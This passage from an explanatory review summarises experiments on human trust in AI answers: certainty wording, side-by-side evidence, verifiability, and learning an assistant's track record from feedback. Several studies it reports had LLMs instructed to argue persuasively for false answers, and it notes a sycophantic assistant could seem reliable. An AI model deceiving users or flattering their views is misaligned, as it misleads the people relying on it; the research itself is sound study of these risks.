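Medium-length texts had a large advantage, but it may have little to do with length. Each question came with only one text, so the seven wrong answers were split among three lengths, and one or two easy errors in the middle group could have produced the peak. Friedman and colleagues did not control length systematically, and they recommend that future studies do so while keeping the information the same at each length.

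The results for short and long texts agree better with those of the larger study, because extra length brought little improvement in either study. The medium-length result is harder to compare because the workshop study's texts ranged from 42 to 150 words. Even the shortest was longer than a typical short explanation in the earlier experiments, and many of the medium ones would have counted as long.

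Every wrong answer in the study followed reasoning that supported the opposite conclusion, and some participants noticed a "switch at the end". Participants still accepted about half of these answers at medium length and around 70% or more at the other lengths. The researchers observed that people tended to defer to the conclusion instead of checking it against the reasoning.

### Sounding certain and being right

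*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separately varied whether an AI's reasoning was sound and how certain it sounded. (This is a different Sun from the study of invented facts about users.) Sixty-eight people read an AI's answers to six factual questions, three with sound reasoning and three with deliberately flawed reasoning. One question asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly said no, but the flawed reasoning placed Miami first in California and then on the Atlantic. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

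| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 |
| Certain | 96% | 4.14 |
| No statement | 91% | 3.97 |
| Uncertain | 84% | 3.75 |

People noticed the quality of the reasoning and trusted sound reasoning more. But one sentence about certainty affected acceptance at least as much. Acceptance differed by 12 points between certain and uncertain wording, and by 8 points between sound and flawed reasoning. The wording gave no indication of whether the reasoning was sound, because the researchers had paired it equally often with both kinds.

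The 8-point effect may not mean that people made better decisions. In the Miami example, anyone who rejected the answer because of its flawed reasoning rejected a correct answer. Rejecting answers with flawed reasoning might help people catch wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does. Explanations also have little chance of changing people's minds on questions as easy as this one.

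The paper states that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning. The experiment could not have shown this, because it had no condition without reasoning. One group had to press a button to see the reasoning, but neither the button nor a short delay made a significant difference.

### Evidence on the same screen

Few people click on links, so Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence next to an AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess the AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Four of the verdicts were right. Participants could open two documents that the AI had used, then choose to use its verdict or "do more research".

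Everyone saw the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second group read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, for example because the two documents conflicted. The third group read text that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | Opened all the evidence |
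|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

All three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and the explanations made no measurable difference. Of the 208 people, 205 opened at least one document. People named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more often than anything else.

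Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without it. The d′ values were higher than in the experiment with Theta, but this doesn't show that the evidence helped, because the claims were different and "do more research" is an easier choice than committing to the opposite answer.

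People who read an explanation opened less of the evidence than those who didn't, and did about as well. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so they may have saved people some reading. This could become a problem if an explanation misrepresented a document, since fewer readers would open the original. The researchers raise a similar concern about explanations that quote evidence selectively.

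Participants did not always judge the evidence well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people tried to infer a document's reliability from its style. One wrote that numbers and data from "respectable sources" usually persuaded them to side with the AI, although the screen did not identify any sources.

The certainty percentage also influenced people, even though they had the evidence in front of them. They used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right no more often than low-certainty ones, so the percentage was uninformative in this study, though following it could be sensible in ordinary use.

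### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They define improvement as a person and an AI together doing better than either would alone, which could include reaching the same decisions with fewer resources.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Some problems in computer science are similar, because finding a solution can take an extremely long time while checking one is quick. The check may be able to confirm the AI's claim but not refute it, since a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit.

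Most explanations are less helpful than the path. If an AI highlights the words that made it call a hotel review fake, a reader learns something about the AI but still can't tell whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations didn't allow verification, and the human-AI team didn't outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification and the team outperformed both. The other three are unclear because people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced borderline decisions.

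The experiments on factual answers mostly fit the theory. Theta's explanations gave readers few ways to check its answers, and people who had them scored below Theta's 50% accuracy. People with sources alone scored slightly above 50%, and people got 60.1% right on questions where they clicked on a source. The results for matched wording fit too, because people can use a statement of confidence to judge when to doubt an answer, but it doesn't help them find a better one. The theory also fits the finding that adding an LLM's explanation to search results did not help, if the search results already let people check a claim.

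However, many people fail to check even when they have the information they need. Most people who read that Brazil has 213 million of South America's 430 million people accepted the wrong answer, although they needed only to compare the two numbers. In the critical-thinking study, people needed only to compare the conclusion with the sentences above it. An explanation that makes checking possible will not improve decisions unless people check, and one that sounds complete may discourage them from doing so.

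Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness hardly matters for decisions about individual cases. The experiment with Theta supports this. ChatGPT wrote the answers and Perplexity AI, a search engine that uses LLMs, supplied the links, so the links did not show how ChatGPT had reached its answers, but they still helped. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions because faithfulness still matters for other purposes, such as finding out whether a system is biased.

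They describe verifiability as a spectrum, and film recommendations are near the hard-to-verify end. A link to audience scores would let Anna check whether nine in ten viewers who loved *Interstellar* gave *Dark Water* top marks, but not whether she will enjoy it herself.

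## Repeated advice with and without feedback

A reader who can't check an answer can consider how often the assistant has been right before. If its last ten film recommendations bored Anna, she has a reason to doubt the eleventh, however good the explanation sounds. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an LLM is from a few conversations with it. They did when they saw the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an LLM that had been wrong every time persuaded them about as often as one that had been right every time.

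### Four conversations and a test

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions. One question was which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates forwards (it moves forwards too). Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, spending an average of just over a minute per question, and answered those five again.

The first four conversations gave the model a track record. They covered four questions that the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, and its instructions allowed it to lie. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's answer, which she was unsure of and which was about as likely to be right as wrong.

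These students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Another 128 students, in the second experiment, did not. The table shows how many chose the model's answer after the fifth conversation:

| Model's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students followed the always-right model significantly more than the always-wrong one. But 61% still followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) lists three ways learning from feedback can fail: people's beliefs about an AI may not change, may change too little, or, as here, may change without affecting how much they rely on it.

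The results without feedback are harder to interpret. About nine in ten students followed the model whatever its record, so a good record could hardly have raised that share. The two experiments also took place at different times, so the students may have differed in other ways.

### Confident students with the right answer

The third experiment dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the final question, they gave each student the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Confidence in these answers averaged 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had conversations as before, while the rest saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons.

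| | Model always right before | Model always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 48% and 38% was not significant (p = 0.351), so it does not show that a bad record made the model more persuasive. With 97 students in the two groups combined, the margin of error on that difference is about 20 percentage points either way, so a good record may still have helped a little even without feedback. The evidence that feedback matters is much stronger. In conversations, the model's record made a 46-point difference with feedback and a 10-point difference in the opposite direction without it, a contrast that would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001).

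### Judging by the record and judging by the reasons

Feedback also did some harm. Students whose model had always been right learned from feedback that it was reliable, and then it gave them wrong advice. Among those who had seen feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. With about 50 students in each group, that gap is unlikely to be chance.

Track records can help Anna choose between two assistants. But an assistant's record is the same whether a given answer is right or wrong, so it can only make her more or less willing to accept that assistant's answers in general. To tell its good answers from its bad ones (discrimination), she needs something that differs between them, such as the reasons it gives.

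Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and then falls rather than rises. The results without feedback fit this, since students followed the model readily from the start. The increase from 38% to 67% suggests that people can also gain trust when it starts lower.

The hints came without explanations, so they show the effect of the model's track record alone. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of following a hint by about five and the odds of following the model after a conversation by about eight. These effects did not differ significantly, so the researchers suggest that people treat an LLM's answer as a cue whose value they learn, whether or not it comes with an explanation. There is too little data to establish that the effects are equal. The 6% in the table represents about three students, and the record had a slightly larger effect in conversations when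 measured by how far students' confidence moved (p = 0.049).

Across all groups, conversations led 42% of students to give up a correct answer, compared with 17% for hints. In this case, giving reasons made a wrong answer much more persuasive.

An earlier experiment compared records and explanations directly. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw which facts had influenced the AI, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved:

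weight of advice = (revised prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction).

If Anna first predicts 40%, the AI predicts 60% and she moves to 50%, the weight she gives its advice is 0.5. Learning the outcomes raised this weight more, and more reliably, than explanations did, but neither improved predictions much. People who saw outcomes sometimes moved past the AI's prediction (Anna moves to 70%, a weight of 1.5) or away from it (she drops to 30%, a weight of −0.5). They were especially likely to move away after the AI had misled them.

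### When arguing for the truth helped

If readers can judge reasons, a model should persuade more people when it argues for the truth. Jones and colleagues found this only under some conditions. In the first conversation, before the model had any record, it won over 82% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 60% when it was wrong. These were questions that people felt about 90% sure of. On final questions, where average confidence was only 47%, the figures were 81% and 78%. (These totals combine several experiments and leave out the final questions on which the model always argued for a wrong answer.)

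The researchers estimate that the truth had an advantage of about one point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this increase arose because confident people who were right were harder to mislead. Confident people who were wrong were almost as easy to correct as unconfident ones.

Confidence alone was not enough to persuade most students. On the first four questions of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones after a conversation in which the model disagreed with them. With hints, they accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones. Students in the conversations must have been judging the arguments. Yet by the fifth question, they followed a model that had argued only for false answers about as often as one that had argued only for true ones.

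Part of the advantage came from conversations in which the model conceded. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills a jar on day 10, and asked when the jar was half full. When the model had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Without the conversations that included concessions, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), although it still grew with confidence.

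Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

### LLMs and human advisers

The fourth experiment replaced some of the LLM advisers with people. Each of the 263 decision-makers, recruited online, had either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, with the same instructions to persuade. All the decision-makers saw the correct answers afterwards. Across all five conversations, their final answers matched the adviser's 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person.

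Those figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. On the last question, where advisers always disagreed, the rates were about 71% and 49%:

| Last question | LLM | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time before | 55% | 45% |
| Arguing for the truth | 78% | 65% |
| Arguing for a falsehood | 63% | 33% |

A good record helped the LLM much more than it helped human advisers (p = 0.002). If readers went by the record alone, it should have helped both equally. The human advisers may have benefited less because their explanations contained more errors. Even when they argued for a right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with 5% of the LLM's. One adviser, for example, claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Alternatively, readers may expect a machine to be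 more consistent than a person, and so treat its record as a better guide.

Arguing for the true answer helped human advisers significantly and the LLM only marginally (p = 0.06), but the difference between these effects was not significant. Human advisers did worst when they argued for a false answer they had initially rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time, possibly because they were bad at lying.

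The LLM's messages were also about four times as long as people's. In a separate study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and elite competitive debaters try to change people's views on British policy issues. Even after coaching, the debaters moved opinion 4.1 percentage points less than the AI did. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Much of the gap between LLMs and people therefore seems to come from LLMs supplying more information in the same time, and a reader in a short conversation has little chance to check it all.

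### Learning about an adviser without feedback

People can sometimes learn who is reliable without ever seeing the right answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) had 46 people complete 500 trials judging which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four simulated advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Even participants who got no feedback on individual trials were influenced more by the more accurate advisers.

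They could do this by noticing how often an adviser agreed with them. If a is the share of questions a person gets right and b is the adviser's share, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

of two-option questions. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. Disagreement on questions she feels sure of tells her even more. But if she is right only half the time, she will agree with every adviser on 50% of questions, however good or bad they are.

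Jones and colleagues deliberately created this last situation. Their students got half of the first four questions wrong, and the model agreed with them on half, however accurate it was. This isolated the effect of feedback, but it meant the students couldn't judge the model by how often it agreed with them, as people often can. Someone who knows a subject fairly well might notice that an assistant is unreliable without being told the correct answers.

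Agreement can also be a misleading sign of accuracy. In a second experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, some advisers tended to make the same mistakes as the participant. Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and their ratings did not reliably reflect the advisers' accuracy. A sycophantic AI assistant could seem reliable for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that people grow warier of an LLM as they use it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right answers on some questions and wrong ones on others. Claude's success in persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. People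 who had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice less often (60.5%, against 72.6%).

Such people may have been harder to persuade anyway, though the researchers found no similar drop with human persuaders. They did not vary feedback, so the study did not directly test whether people need it. The result does suggest that confident disagreement can damage an LLM's reputation. Payment for correct answers may have helped, since the students in the other study had no such incentive.

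### How far the results extend

The questions were deliberately difficult. In a trial run, people got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, because many of the questions have counterintuitive answers. People would have a better chance of catching a false argument on subjects they know better.

The models also argued for positions the researchers had assigned, and no ordinary assistant is wrong every time. Real assistants differ much less in accuracy, so their records are harder to learn. An assistant that is right 90% of the time gets four questions in a row right 66% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time does so 41% of the time, so four marked answers would hardly distinguish them. But an assistant that makes honest mistakes doesn't choose which answers to defend, and its errors may be less persuasive than arguments written to deceive.

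Five short conversations in one sitting are a poor model of months of use. Over that time, people might slowly notice an assistant's weaknesses, or grow attached to it and stop looking for them. The finding that an LLM's record makes no difference without feedback comes only from students at one American university, because everyone in the fourth experiment saw the correct answers. The finding that the record matters with feedback has wider support, since it held for both the students and the older adults recruited online.

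### Where everyday use supplies feedback

People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know, so they have difficulty noticing its mistakes. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. Even then, a failed job application may have little to do with the advice. Some historical, political and personal questions are never settled.

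Other uses do supply prompt feedback. A programmer can run the code an assistant has written, and a student can look at the answer key. Ahn and colleagues give the example of asking a voice assistant about the day's weather. Here people have a reasonable chance of learning how often an assistant is right, as long as they remember the results. *The Belief Update Gate* suggests that systems could show users a running summary of past performance, so they don't have to keep count.

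Film recommendations provide partial feedback. Anna knows by the end of the evening whether she enjoyed *Dark Water*, but not whether she would have enjoyed the films she turned down. She also can't judge the explanation's accuracy by whether she enjoyed the film. If she loves it, she may trust the daughter explanation more, even though the system never used that theme.
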